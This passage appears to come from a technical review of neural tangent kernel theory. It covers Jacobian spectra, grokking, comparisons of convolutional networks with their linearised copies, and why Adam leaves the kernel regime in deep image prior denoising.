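Their formula for γ_i implies that this happens slowly in wide networks. With 64 units per layer and half of them active, ten extra layers widen the ratio between the two largest singular values by a factor of only about 1.17. The effect depends on depth relative to width, so it vanishes in the infinite-width limit. The gradient for any layer's weights contains a product of this kind from the layers above it, so separation in that product should also concentrate the spectrum of J, but Haas and colleagues do not calculate by how much. For training, they derive an approximate rule in which larger singular values grow faster, and support it with experiments on networks whose active units never change.

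*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains why J can keep changing long after a network has fitted its training data. In grokking, a network classifies its training examples correctly early on but starts to predict new ones correctly only thousands of steps later. The theory covers networks trained on the squared loss with weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the parameters θ. It also assumes that multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^D, as happens in a ReLU network with D layers and no biases.

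If the kernel is constant, weight decay keeps the residual from reaching zero. Training leaves a fraction

Dλ/(σ_i² + Dλ)

of target component i unfitted, the same form as in ridge regression. For the three-component model with Dλ = 0.01, that is 1% of the fast component, 9% of the middle one and 50% of the slow one. In a real network these leftover errors go on changing J. Pracher and colleagues write Λ for the kernel's strength along one pattern of the target and y for the target's component there. For a network with D = 2 they obtain

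dΛ/dt = 2λ ( ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ ),

where a measures how strongly the residual changes the kernel. The residual pushes Λ up, weight decay pulls it down, and the whole process takes about 1/(ηλ) steps. If ηλ is 10^(−4), the kernel goes on changing for some 10,000 steps after the fit.

Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo a prime number, where the useful patterns are known waves. In a two-layer network, those patterns kept strengthening in JJ^T after training accuracy had reached its maximum. The delay before generalisation scaled as 1/(ηλ) across an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and also across a smaller grid of transformers. The scaling alone is weak evidence that J changes, because linear models with weight decay can show it too, as they acknowledge. The measured growth of the useful patterns is stronger evidence. The equation for Λ also assumes that a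 is positive and nearly constant, which they do not derive from the network.

### When the starting spectrum is enough

Apart from the effect of finite step size, the initial Jacobian determines the first steps of plain gradient descent. For the deep decoder, it also identified the smooth patterns that stayed strongest for thousands of steps. It is a poorer guide to how long training takes. If ResNet-20's Jacobian had stayed constant, 48% of the label energy would have had to be learned along directions outside the 50 strongest. Because the Jacobian turned towards the labels, a forecast from the initial spectrum would have underestimated how fast the network fits both correct and wrong labels, and so overestimated how much label noise remains unfitted after a long training run.

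How soon the spectrum needs to be remeasured during training depends on the network. For residual networks trained with SGD, it is within the first few epochs, and for Kopitkov and Indelman's image regression, it is within several thousand iterations. The spectrum also needs to be remeasured after a cut in the learning rate, or after training with weight decay for roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. The analysis can restart at any of these points because Oymak and colleagues' theorem holds for arbitrary starting weights.

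The ratio ‖J^T r‖²/‖r‖² can reveal that J has changed with much less computation, since full-batch training already computes both norms. It is the average of the σ_i², weighted by the residual's energy along each pattern. If J is constant and the step size is at most 1/σ_1², the residual's components with larger σ_i shrink faster, which shifts the weight toward smaller σ_i. The ratio then can't rise, so a rise proves that J has changed. In the model f = ab, started from small parameters, the ratio equals the kernel and rises throughout training. A falling ratio doesn't show whether J has changed, since J can rotate while the ratio falls.

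## Convolutional networks trained beside their linearised copies

A change in J shows that a network has left the kernel regime, but doesn't show how much this affects what the network learns. To measure the effect, researchers compare a network with its linearised copy, trained from the same random weights. The copy keeps its starting Jacobian, so any difference between the two comes from changes in J. Most of these comparisons use convolutional image classifiers, and their results conflict. In some, the two models stay very close, while in others the network's final accuracy is more than 30 percentage points higher.

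### Two models from one set of weights

The linearised model is a linear regression whose fixed features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, taken at the random starting weights. It has one weight for each network parameter, starting at zero. Both models can be trained on the same batches in the same order. They can then be compared strictly, by whether their outputs on individual examples stay close at every step, or more loosely, by whether they reach similar accuracy.

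The linearised copy takes more computation to train than the network itself, because with L classes it needs L backward passes per example instead of one. For this reason, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) used only ten of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*.

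### LeNet and AlexNet

Samarin, Roth and Belius trained two well-known convolutional classifiers on the squared loss, using SGD with momentum and weight decay. They trained LeNet (about 60,000 parameters) to classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and AlexNet (about 60 million) to distinguish ten kinds of snake using 13,000 ImageNet pictures. They then repeated the experiments with every layer several times wider.

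| Data | Network | Width | Linearised model's test accuracy | Network's test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | Standard | 93.2% | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 60 times standard | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | Standard | 42.3% | 62.5% | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 60 times standard | 65.6% | 78.8% | 13.2 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | AlexNet | Standard | 35.2% | 53.8% | 18.6 |
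| Ten ImageNet classes | AlexNet | 4 times standard | 39.2% | 57.0% | 17.8 |

At standard width, LeNet and its linearised copy immediately began to give different outputs on individual MNIST images. Their outputs still differed at three and five times that width, but were more alike in wider networks. The standard-width copy did about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels, so its random convolutional features gave it almost no advantage.

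The smallest gap in the table is on MNIST at 60 times the width, where the linearised model still makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the network, misclassifying 1.1% of the test images against 0.6%. The closeness theorems for smooth activations predict that the difference between the two models' outputs shrinks as one over the square root of the width, or about eightfold for 60 times the width. The accuracy gap shrank twelvefold on MNIST but only by a third on CIFAR-10. This comparison is rough because accuracy is not proportional to the difference in outputs, but a LeNet with some 200 million parameters was evidently still far from the kernel regime on CIFAR-10. Samarin and colleagues take this as a sign that harder data require more feature learning.

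The AlexNet results are weak evidence about the effect of width. The test set has only 500 images, so chance alone shifts each accuracy by about two points, more than the change in the gap from 18.6 to 17.8.

### Why the linearised models do not fit their training data

The linearised models also did badly on their training data. At standard width they correctly classified 92.9% of the training images in MNIST, 42.9% in CIFAR-10 and 54.7% in the snake dataset. The linearised LeNet's training and test accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by less than a percentage point, so nearly all of its error is bias (signal it has not fitted) and very little comes from fitting noise.

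On CIFAR-10, the linearised copies of narrow networks failed partly because they have too few parameters. LeNet has 60,000 parameters at standard width and about 240,000 at twice that width, both fewer than the 500,000 output values, so its linearised copies cannot match arbitrary labels. But AlexNet has 60 million parameters for 130,000 output values, and its linearised copy still failed.

To explain this, Samarin and colleagues computed the effective rank of J on 600 images, where J has 6,000 rows. To calculate the effective rank, they divided each singular value by the sum of all of them and took the exponential of the entropy of the resulting fractions. A matrix with n equal singular values has an effective rank of n, and one with a single dominant singular value has an effective rank near 1. The three-component model, with singular values 1, 0.32 and 0.1, has an effective rank of about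 2.2.

The effective rank of J rose with width but stayed far below 6,000 for both networks at every width tested, so a few patterns in J are strong and most are weak. Samarin and colleagues suspect that fitting all the labels requires moving along patterns with very small singular values, and that SGD does this too slowly to finish. If so, the linearised model can fit its training data but needs more than 100 epochs.

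In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach computed the spectrum of JJ^T for VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional classifier, at its random starting weights. They used 500 images with ten outputs each, which gives 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest (0.2%) were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell roughly as 1/i with rank i. There are also ten classes, so these ten eigenvalues probably belong to the patterns that raise one class's output equally for all images. On these figures, the weakest component takes roughly 5,000 times as many steps to learn as the strongest.

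The spectrum looked much the same when random pixels replaced the photographs, so the architecture is responsible for most of its shape. Fast decay in the spectrum lets a generator fit an image before the noise in it, and also keeps a linearised classifier from fitting most of its labels.

### Wide networks with conflicting results

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach also compared accuracies, but they approximated the linearised network by rescaling the original network's output. They subtracted the initial output and multiplied the rest by a factor α. When α is large, training is lazy, meaning that the network behaves much like its linearised copy. As they raised α from 1 to 10⁷ for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy dropped sharply and then levelled off.

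They then widened VGG-11 to 8 times its usual number of channels and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, to 7 times. With α at 10 million, practically every ReLU unit was on for the same test images before and after training, which strongly suggests that the model was linear in its parameters.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | 99.9% | 89.7% |
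| Its linearised version | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, 7 times wider | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Its linearised version | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gaps are 28 and 34 points. Linearity alone does not explain them, because two other methods that train a linear classifier on fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same data. Gradients at random weights are poor features, or at least features from which SGD learns slowly.

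In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels in every layer, alongside its linearised copy, on all of CIFAR-10, using the squared loss and SGD with momentum. The two models' losses, accuracies and outputs on individual images followed each other closely.

Samarin and colleagues noticed that this network seems to have stopped at a training accuracy somewhat below 80%, and that a gap in test accuracy was opening towards the end. The length of training could therefore explain much of the conflict, because every network follows its linearised model at first, and the networks that beat their linear versions by 28 and 34 points had reached over 99% training accuracy. A lack of channels cannot explain the conflict, since a ResNet-18 at 7 times its usual width has more than 3,000 channels in its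 widest layers.

The step size is another possible explanation. Lee and colleagues kept it small enough for training to approximate continuous gradient descent, as the theory assumes, whereas Samarin and colleagues chose the step size that gave their network its best accuracy. Samarin and colleagues acknowledge that smaller steps might improve the agreement, but think feature learning is the main reason for the gap. The experiments also differ in architecture and loss function, so comparing them does not separate these causes. Lee and colleagues found that the difference between a network and its copy grows with the size of the data set and shrinks with width.

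### Accuracy at infinite width

An infinitely wide network trained on the squared loss needs no training steps at all. Its final prediction for a new input x is

k(x)^T K^(−1) y,

where K is the infinite-width kernel on the training data, k(x) holds the kernel's values between x and each training input, and y is the list of labels. Solving for the end point directly fits every component of the labels, however weak, so slow training is no longer a possible excuse for low accuracy.

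Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute this kernel for convolutional networks. For networks with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the last layer, the calculation covers every pair of pixels for every pair of images, or about 2.6 × 10^15 values per layer on the CIFAR-10 training set. They compared the kernel with ordinary networks of 1,024 channels, trained by SGD without batch normalisation or data augmentation, and averaged the networks' results over three runs.

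| Layers | Network, no pooling | Infinite-width kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Infinite-width kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

With pooling and 21 layers, the kernel scores 77.1% and the network 83.3%. This gap of about 6 points is far smaller than the gaps of 28 and 34 points for VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The architectures differ, but the contrast suggests that incomplete fitting causes much of the finite linearised models' shortfall and fixed features cause a smaller part.

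Without pooling, the kernel is more accurate than networks of up to six layers and less accurate than deeper ones. Going from 3 to 21 layers raises the network's accuracy by almost 16 points and leaves the kernel's unchanged. This agrees with Bietti and Bach's result that, for fully connected networks, depth hardly changes what a ReLU kernel can learn. The benefit of depth in these networks must come from changes in J or from finite width.

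The kernel of a finite network at its starting weights can perform differently from the infinite-width kernel. Arora and colleagues also built kernels from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels and used them to tell airplanes from cars. Without pooling, these kernels reached 85% to 89%, against 92% to 93% for the exact infinite-width kernel. With pooling, they scored 51% to 57% for networks of 3 to 11 layers, which is close to chance, but 90.7% for 21 layers. Random variation between networks probably explains the loss of a few points, but the near-chance scores look more like a numerical problem.

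In experiments on fully connected networks, Lee and colleagues found that a network's own starting Jacobian predicted its training curves more accurately than the infinite-width kernel did. At width k, a finite network's kernel differs from the infinite-width limit by order 1/√k, while training changed it by only about 1/k in their measurements.

### Weight sharing without pooling

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position (weight sharing), so shifting an object in the input shifts its representation by the same amount. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* that this property can lose its effect entirely when the number of channels goes to infinity.

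Convolutional networks have been compared with locally connected ones, in which each unit still receives input from a small patch but every position has its own filter. The infinite-width kernel of either network is built from the covariances between activations, with one entry for each pair of images and each pair of positions. Weight sharing affects only the entries for two different positions, which are zero in a locally connected network. Without pooling, the last layer has separate weights for each position, so the final kernel adds up only the entries in which the two positions coincide. In each layer, those entries depend only on same-position entries in the layer before, so the two networks have identical kernels.

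Pooling restores the effect of weight sharing because it averages over positions before the last layer, and so uses the kernel entries for all pairs of positions. This is one reason pooling raises the kernel's accuracy by 6 to 13 points in the results of Arora and colleagues.

Novak and colleagues' proof covers the kernel of a network in which only the last layer trains, not the full tangent kernel. The argument appears to carry over, because the recursion that Arora and colleagues derived for the tangent kernel has the same structure and, without pooling, also uses only entries with coinciding positions.

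The accuracies on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Among models without pooling, the best convolutional kernel scored 67.1%. Convolutional networks trained to fit all their data scored 66.7% with a small learning rate and 75.2% with a large one and ReLU units. The large-rate networks reached 82.4% when they did not have to fit every training image. Fully connected and locally connected networks showed no such advantage over their kernels. Novak and colleagues conjecture that weight sharing gives finite networks an advantage that infinite ones lack, provided the learning rate is right. The convolutional networks matched the kernel with a small learning rate and beat it with a large one, which suggests that step size also contributes to the gaps in other experiments.

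An image generator, by contrast, outputs the pixels themselves, so the entries for pairs of positions are the entries of JJ^T that couple one pixel to another, and these remain with infinitely many channels. The loss of weight sharing is therefore a reason to distrust infinite-width results for classifiers without pooling, but not the calculated spectra of generators.

Better kernels can recover much of the lost accuracy. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) added local average pooling, which averages over small neighbourhoods and has much the same effect as training on slightly shifted copies of each image. They also passed the images through a single layer of filters made from random image patches and added mirror images to the data. The resulting kernel, which again corresponds to training only the last layer, classified 89% of CIFAR-10 correctly.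 This matched AlexNet and was the best result they knew of at the time for a classifier that is not a trained neural network. Well-designed fixed features can therefore be good enough for CIFAR-10, but this is not evidence that ordinary networks rely on fixed features.

### Width, tuning and repetition

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the memory of a single graphics processor limits how wide the networks in these experiments can be. Samarin and colleagues reached 60 times the standard width for LeNet but only 4 times for AlexNet, and the widest AlexNets needed a processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Results at these widths cannot show whether AlexNet would ever match its linearised copy, but Samarin and colleagues consider it unlikely that the gap between the two would close almost completely at infinite width.

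The choice of training settings can favour one of the two models. When Samarin and colleagues trained the linearised AlexNet with the settings they had tuned for the network, the accuracy gap between the two models was about 25 points at standard width and 21 at four times the width. Raising the learning rate tenfold and lowering the weight decay reduced both gaps to about 18. About seven points of the gap at standard width were due to tuning, and the gap no longer narrowed with width. Identical settings are appropriate for testing whether the two models follow the same path, but each model should be tuned separately when comparing accuracies.

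Samarin and colleagues report each accuracy from a single run. Variation between runs could easily change which of two neighbouring widths is more accurate, though not produce a gap of 20 points.

All of these experiments linearise the network around random weights. Fort and colleagues found that ResNet-20's kernel improves greatly within the first few epochs, so a copy linearised a little later would probably be much closer to the final network. But it would already include some of the feature learning that the comparison was meant to detect.

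### What the linearised model can still predict

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argued in 2021 that linearised networks can rank tasks by how difficult they are for the real network, even where their own accuracy is poor. The LeNet results are consistent with this, since both LeNet and its linearised copy do much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but almost any classifier would produce that ranking.

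Arora and colleagues computed their kernels from only 2,000 training images and found that the kernels' accuracies, between 41% and 52%, correlated strongly with those of the fully trained networks. They suggest using such small kernels to choose between architectures. Most of that correlation arises because pooling improves both the networks and the kernels. Among the networks without pooling, the 21-layer network is 15 percentage points more accurate than the 4-layer one, but the small kernel is about equally accurate at those two depths and most accurate at 6 layers.

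Huang and Deng list similar uses in their review. Researchers have used the kernel's spectrum to predict whether a network will train at all, how fast, and how sensitive it is to its starting weights. Huang and Deng consider the fixed kernel a good diagnostic tool, but one that cannot describe how a network adapts its internal representation.

*Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compares how well ResNet-18 and VGG-11 fit individual CIFAR-10 training examples with how well their linearised versions do at the same training loss. It groups the examples by consistency score, an estimate of how reliably networks classify an example that they have not trained on. At equal loss, the network had fitted the easy examples, those with high scores, better than the linearised model had, and the hard ones worse. In a run with noisy examples, the network began to memorise them later than the linearised model did and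 reached a higher test accuracy.

The convolutional network and its linearised copy both learn easy examples before hard ones, but the network separates them more sharply. One would expect this if J strengthens mainly along patterns the network is already learning, as in the measured spectra. The formula for a fixed J would then predict the order correctly but underestimate how well early stopping works.

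### A convolutional network on one signal

The agreement is much better when the network fits only one signal. Alkhouri and colleagues used a three-layer convolutional network with 256 channels and ReLU activations to denoise a one-dimensional square wave. They trained the network by gradient descent, and separately applied the update with JJ^T fixed at its value for the starting weights. The two PSNR curves were very similar throughout.

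The conditions favoured the linear theory. A single signal has far fewer output values than a set of 50,000 labelled images, and Lee and colleagues found that agreement improves as the data set gets smaller. Training also used plain gradient descent on the squared loss. PSNR is a single number for the whole signal, so similar PSNR curves do not prove that each component was fitted at the predicted time.

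In the same experiment, the spectrum depended strongly on depth. The largest eigenvalue of JJ^T was more than 4,000 times the smallest for the three-layer network, and more than 10^10 times the smallest for the network with 15 hidden layers. At the largest stable step size, gradient descent on the linearised version of the deeper network would need at least five billion steps to reduce the error component with the smallest eigenvalue to 37% of its initial value. In practice, it would fit neither the noise nor the signal along such patterns.

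## Gradient descent and Adam on a single noisy image

The frozen kernel predicted the PSNR of a convolutional network trained by plain gradient descent to denoise one signal. People who denoise pictures with untrained networks usually use Adam instead. Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, trained the same networks with both optimisers on the same noisy pictures. With random noise as the input, as in the original deep image prior, networks trained with Adam reached a PSNR up to 14 dB higher than those trained with gradient descent.

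### The kernel of a network with trainable filters

Their simplest network has one hidden layer of c channels. Each channel convolves the input with its own randomly initialized 11-by-11 filter and applies ReLU. The output at each pixel is a weighted sum of the channels at that pixel. The filters and output weights are all trainable, whereas Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's generator has fixed filters.

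The derivatives with respect to the output weights are of order one, but those with respect to the filter weights shrink as 1/√c, because each contains an output weight of about that size. In a wide network the output weights therefore account for nearly all of JJ^T, and training the filters hardly affects the output.

The entry of JJ^T for pixels i and j is then a sum over channels of the products of the activations at the two pixels. Let p_i be the patch of the input centred on pixel i, written as a list of numbers, and let δ be the angle between p_i and p_j. As the number of channels grows, the entry tends, up to a constant factor, to the term that trained output weights add to a fully connected ReLU kernel, with patches in place of inputs:

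(‖p_i‖ ‖p_j‖/π) [sin δ + (π − δ) cos δ].

For patches of length one, this is 1 if they are identical, 0.61 if they are 60 degrees apart, 0.32 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

For a deeper network, Tachella and colleagues build the kernel layer by layer. They apply the ReLU formula to the covariance from the layer below, then average the result over matching positions in the two patches. To this they add the kernel of the layers below, weighted by how often channels are on at both pixels and averaged in the same way. Each layer widens the patches that the kernel compares, up to the network's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect one output pixel.

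### A denoising filter applied repeatedly

At each gradient descent step, the linearised network adds ηJJ^T (y − z) to its output z, where y is the noisy image. In image processing terms, this applies the filter ηJJ^T to the residual y − z, a procedure called twicing that is older than the theory of wide networks. The update at pixel i is a weighted sum of the residuals at all pixels j, with large weights where the patch around j resembles the patch around i.

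A filter of this kind is non-local, because even distant pixels influence each other strongly if their surroundings look alike. For example, it averages a pixel on a roof edge with other pixels along the same edge. A low-pass filter weights pixels by distance alone, so it averages across the edge and blurs it.

Non-local means (NLM) gives pixel j the weight exp(−‖p_i − p_j‖²/s²), where the user chooses s. This weight is almost zero for very different patches, but the network's weight is still 0.32 for perpendicular patches. BM3D also compares patches, using a version of the image that it has already partly denoised.

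The formula makes it possible to denoise an image without training the network. Tachella and colleagues computed a random 2% of the columns of JJ^T and estimated the leading eigenvectors from them with the Nyström method, a standard approximation for large matrices. Denoising an image this way took 3 seconds, compared with 806 seconds for training their autoencoder with Adam.

### What the kernel predicts for random-noise input

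The patches of a random input contain no information about the picture, so the kernel without down- or upsampling has one eigenvalue for the constant image and a second eigenvalue shared by all other patterns, as in Cheng and colleagues' calculation. Tachella and colleagues put the first eigenvalue of the filter at about 0.25 for deep networks and the others at 0.75/d, where d is the number of pixels.

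In a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, 0.75/d is 0.000046, about 5,500 times smaller than the first eigenvalue. The network therefore fits the average brightness almost at once. At the largest step size that keeps the decay smooth, it needs about 5,500 steps to reduce the rest of the error to 37% of its initial value, or about 87,000 steps for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Edges, texture and noise have the same eigenvalue, so early stopping cannot separate them.

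Interpolation between layers turns the kernel into a crude low-pass filter that still does not depend on the picture. If the network's input is the noisy picture itself, the filter compares patches of that picture. Noise affects the comparison only mildly, because each 11-by-11 patch has 363 values across its three colour channels, and independent noise mostly averages out in the product of two patches.

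### The test on nine pictures

Tachella and colleagues used nine standard colour pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. They trained the network with one hidden layer (512 channels), a U-Net with three stages of downsampling and upsampling, and an autoencoder with the same layers as the U-Net but no skip connections. The U-Net and the autoencoder each have 128 channels and about a million weights. They stopped each run when the PSNR no longer improved or after a million steps, and kept the output that best matched the clean picture.

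| Network | Input | Gradient descent (dB) | Steps | Adam (dB) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Random noise | 15.2 | over 1,000,000 | 19.6 | 145,340 |
| One hidden layer | Noisy picture | 27.5 | 69,526 | 27.4 | 64 |
| U-Net | Random noise | 16.5 | 50,054 | 28.3 | 7,692 |
| U-Net | Noisy picture | 27.1 | 5,506 | 28.1 | 74 |
| Autoencoder | Random noise | 15.0 | 50,355 | 29.2 | 10,248 |
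| Autoencoder | Noisy picture | 26.8 | 286,042 | 29.3 | 5,088 |

None of the networks beat the colour versions of NLM and BM3D, which score 30.26 and 31.42 dB on these pictures.

For the network with one hidden layer, the calculated filter scored 15.2 dB with noise as input, the same as gradient descent. With the noisy picture as input, it scored 28.3 dB, slightly more than gradient descent. Tachella and colleagues attribute this small gap to the Nyström approximation, which drops the weakest patterns. Changing the optimiser made no real difference to this network when its input was the noisy picture.

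The scores of 15.0 to 16.5 dB are worse than no denoising, since the untouched picture, with noise of standard deviation 25, has a PSNR of about 20.2 dB. A PSNR of 15.2 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly that of a blank picture with the right average brightness. This is the predicted outcome for the network with one hidden layer, which learns everything except the average brightness very slowly. Adam's 19.6 dB on that network is close to the noisy picture's score, so Adam probably did little more than reproduce its noisy target.

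The kernel explains less about the U-Net and the autoencoder, which interpolate. A low-pass filter that has recovered the broad light and dark areas of a picture should score better than a blank picture, and a linearised network that can fit its target must eventually pass 20.2 dB. In about 50,000 steps, gradient descent neither beat the blank picture nor passed 20.2 dB. The low scores are therefore good evidence that plain gradient descent is extremely slow on these networks, but weaker evidence about how well a low-pass filter with a good stopping time would denoise.

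With the noisy picture as input, gradient descent reached about 27 dB on all three networks, and the simplest one did best. In a separate comparison of plain convolutional networks with the same 13-by-13-pixel receptive field, the shallower ones denoised better under gradient descent. Extra depth does not help in the kernel regime here, just as it adds little to the kernels of fully connected networks.

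The best method also depended on the noise and the picture:

| Noise standard deviation | Autoencoder, Adam, noise input | Autoencoder, Adam, picture input | Calculated filter, picture input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.5 dB | 35.3 dB | 34.5 dB |
| 100 | 24.4 dB | 24.1 dB | 22.3 dB |

Using the noisy picture as input helped when the noise was weak and hurt slightly when it was strong. The fixed filter's results worsened most under strong noise, probably because it computes its similarities once from the noisy picture and never corrects them. Adam with the autoencoder did best on pictures with large smooth areas, such as a house and an aeroplane. The calculated filter did best on a picture of a baboon, whose fur resembles noise.

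### Why Adam leaves the kernel regime

The difference between the optimisers comes from how far they move the weights between hidden layers. Each hidden activation is a sum over the c channels of the layer below, with initial weights of about 1/√c. The error signal that reaches a hidden unit is also of order 1/√c, because it passes back through a small output weight.

The largest stable step size for gradient descent is of order 1/c, and the gradient for a hidden weight is about 1/√c, so the weight moves by about 1/c × 1/√c = c^(−3/2). The changes in the c weights that feed one activation tend to push it in the same direction, so the activation changes by about c × c^(−3/2) = 1/√c, which goes to zero as the network widens.

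Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. This removes the factor of 1/√c from the movement. With a learning rate of order 1/c, the c movements together change the activation by an amount of order one, as large as the activation itself.

| Quantity, with c channels | Gradient descent | Adam |
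|---|---|---|
| Movement of one weight between hidden layers | c^(−3/2) | c^(−1) |
| Length of the whole weight movement | c^(−1/2) | order one |
| Change in a hidden activation | c^(−1/2) | order one |

The second row follows from the first because a layer with c channels has on the order of c² weights, and the total movement is the square root of the sum of their squared changes. Going from 100 channels to 10,000 cuts the total movement tenfold under gradient descent and leaves it unchanged under Adam.

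Tachella and colleagues checked this on the house picture, training the autoencoder with different numbers of channels and repeating each run ten times. The total movement of the hidden weights behaved as in the table. Adam's PSNR rose with every increase in channels, so its advantage is not a side effect of a narrow network. More width therefore does not restore the linearised account, as it does for gradient descent. (Their description of the experiment gives the movement of a single weight under Adam as c^(−1/2), which disagrees with their own analysis. If all c² weights moved that far, the total would grow as √c.)

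The movement carries information about the picture into the filter. The error signal at the last hidden layer depends on the residual y − z, which the convolutions in the backward pass average over patches, so from the first step the signal reflects which patches of the target resemble each other. Under gradient descent, this signal is too weak to change the activations of a wide network. After 500 steps with noise as input, the leading eigenvectors of the last hidden layer's covariance showed features of the picture under Adam but were still uninformative under gradient descent. Training with Adam also aligned the strong patterns of J with the labels for ResNet-20.

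The network with one hidden layer fits this explanation, because it has no weights between hidden layers and Adam did not noticeably change its filter.

Adam also changes the filter at each step from JJ^T to JHJ^T, where H is the diagonal matrix of Adam's rescaling factors. Both H and J change during training. Tachella and colleagues consider a general analysis of this filter intractable because the way it changes depends on the learning rate and Adam's other settings. They describe how the filter can take on the target's structure, but they have no formula that predicts 29.2 dB.

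### Adam with a kernel

Networks trained with Adam can stay in the kernel regime. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) classifies the infinite-width limits of networks trained with optimisers that process each gradient entry separately, including Adam and ordinary gradient descent. With any of these optimisers, the limit either learns features or follows a kernel, depending on how the learning rate shrinks with width.

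Under the default settings of common software, the starting weights shrink with width and all layers share one learning rate. At the largest stable learning rate, ordinary gradient descent is then in the kernel regime, while Adam learns features. Yang and Littwin suggest that this difference may contribute to Adam's success. To keep Adam in a kernel regime, their scaling would require a learning rate of order c^(−3/2) for the weights between hidden layers and 1/c for the output weights, which are the distances these weights move under gradient descent in the analysis above.

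Even then, the residual formula does not hold for Adam. The output's change is a nonlinear function of the residual, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient after summing over all the outputs. The speed at which one component is learned therefore depends on the size of the others, so no set of singular values determines the order of learning.

Their theorems assume a fixed training time and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though they expect the results to carry over. The theorems also imply that a small learning rate is not enough to keep Adam near its kernel, because a rate of order 1/c is tiny in a wide network and still changes the features. This affects *Deep Spectral Prior* (2025), which fits the network to an image's Fourier coefficients and argues that this removes the need for early stopping. Its theorem assumes that the network learns low frequencies first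 under gradient descent or under Adam with a small learning rate. The frozen kernel justifies that assumption for gradient descent on suitable architectures, but not for Adam.

### Is the deep image prior a low-pass filter?

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi attribute denoising to fixed interpolating filters, which concentrate the spectrum of J on smooth patterns. Tachella and colleagues reply that a low-pass filter oversmooths edges and fine detail, so it cannot explain the quality of the original deep image prior.

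For gradient descent, both papers derive the same update from a nearly constant J. Both conclude that a wide network with random-noise input has a filter fixed by its architecture, and that interpolation makes this filter low-pass. They disagree on how much the theory explains about networks trained with Adam, which Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's theorem does not cover.

The results table shows that architecture still matters under Adam. With random-noise input, Adam reached 19.6 dB on the network without interpolation and 29.2 dB on the autoencoder. The autoencoder also has eight hidden layers instead of one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of interpolation.

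Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, varied one component at a time. Removing the upsampling from a six-layer decoder made denoising much worse, and shrinking the network did not compensate. A version whose trainable filters were all 1-by-1 still denoised as long as it kept its upsampling. Networks with trainable 3-by-3 filters and no upsampling also denoised, but they stopped denoising as they grew.

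They then replaced the interpolation with custom filters that suppress high frequencies to different degrees. Stronger suppression generally delayed the best step at which to stop. On finely textured pictures, that step rose from 2,424 with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which suppresses high frequencies least, to 4,957 with the strongest filter. The strongest filter needed no early stopping, but it blurred the output and gave the lowest peak PSNR. Bilinear interpolation, which suppresses high frequencies moderately, worked well on both smooth and textured pictures. Upsampling with trainable filters fitted the noise sooner than bilinear upsampling.

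These results support Heckel and Soltanolkotabi on the role of interpolation, but they do not show that the filter stays fixed, because Liu and colleagues compared architectures, not optimisers. A network could start with a low-pass filter that keeps out most of the noise and then sharpen it with features from the picture. The autoencoder's results fit this account, since it denoises from random input only with Adam, and Adam is not enough when the network has a single hidden layer and no interpolation.

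Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's own scores are inconclusive. They added the same noise to all three colour channels, which probably helps explain why BM3D did so badly in their comparison. The colour versions of BM3D and NLM judge similarity from the brightness, a weighted average of the channels in which independent noise would partly cancel but identical noise does not. They also tested a deep decoder with too few parameters to fit much noise, trained nearly to convergence without early stopping. It reached 27.84 dB, only 0.24 dB less than the over-parameterised version with early stopping. Most of the decoder's performance on this test therefore comes from what its architecture can represent, and little from the order of learning.

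Later work has mostly confirmed that the input shapes the filter. *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (2026), a review with its own experiments, computed the four leading eigenvectors of JJ^T for an X-ray scan of a walnut. They resembled the walnut more closely when the input was a quick standard reconstruction of the scan than when it was random noise. Alkhouri and colleagues describe a related experiment from 2024, in which reconstructions improved as the network's input came closer to the true image.

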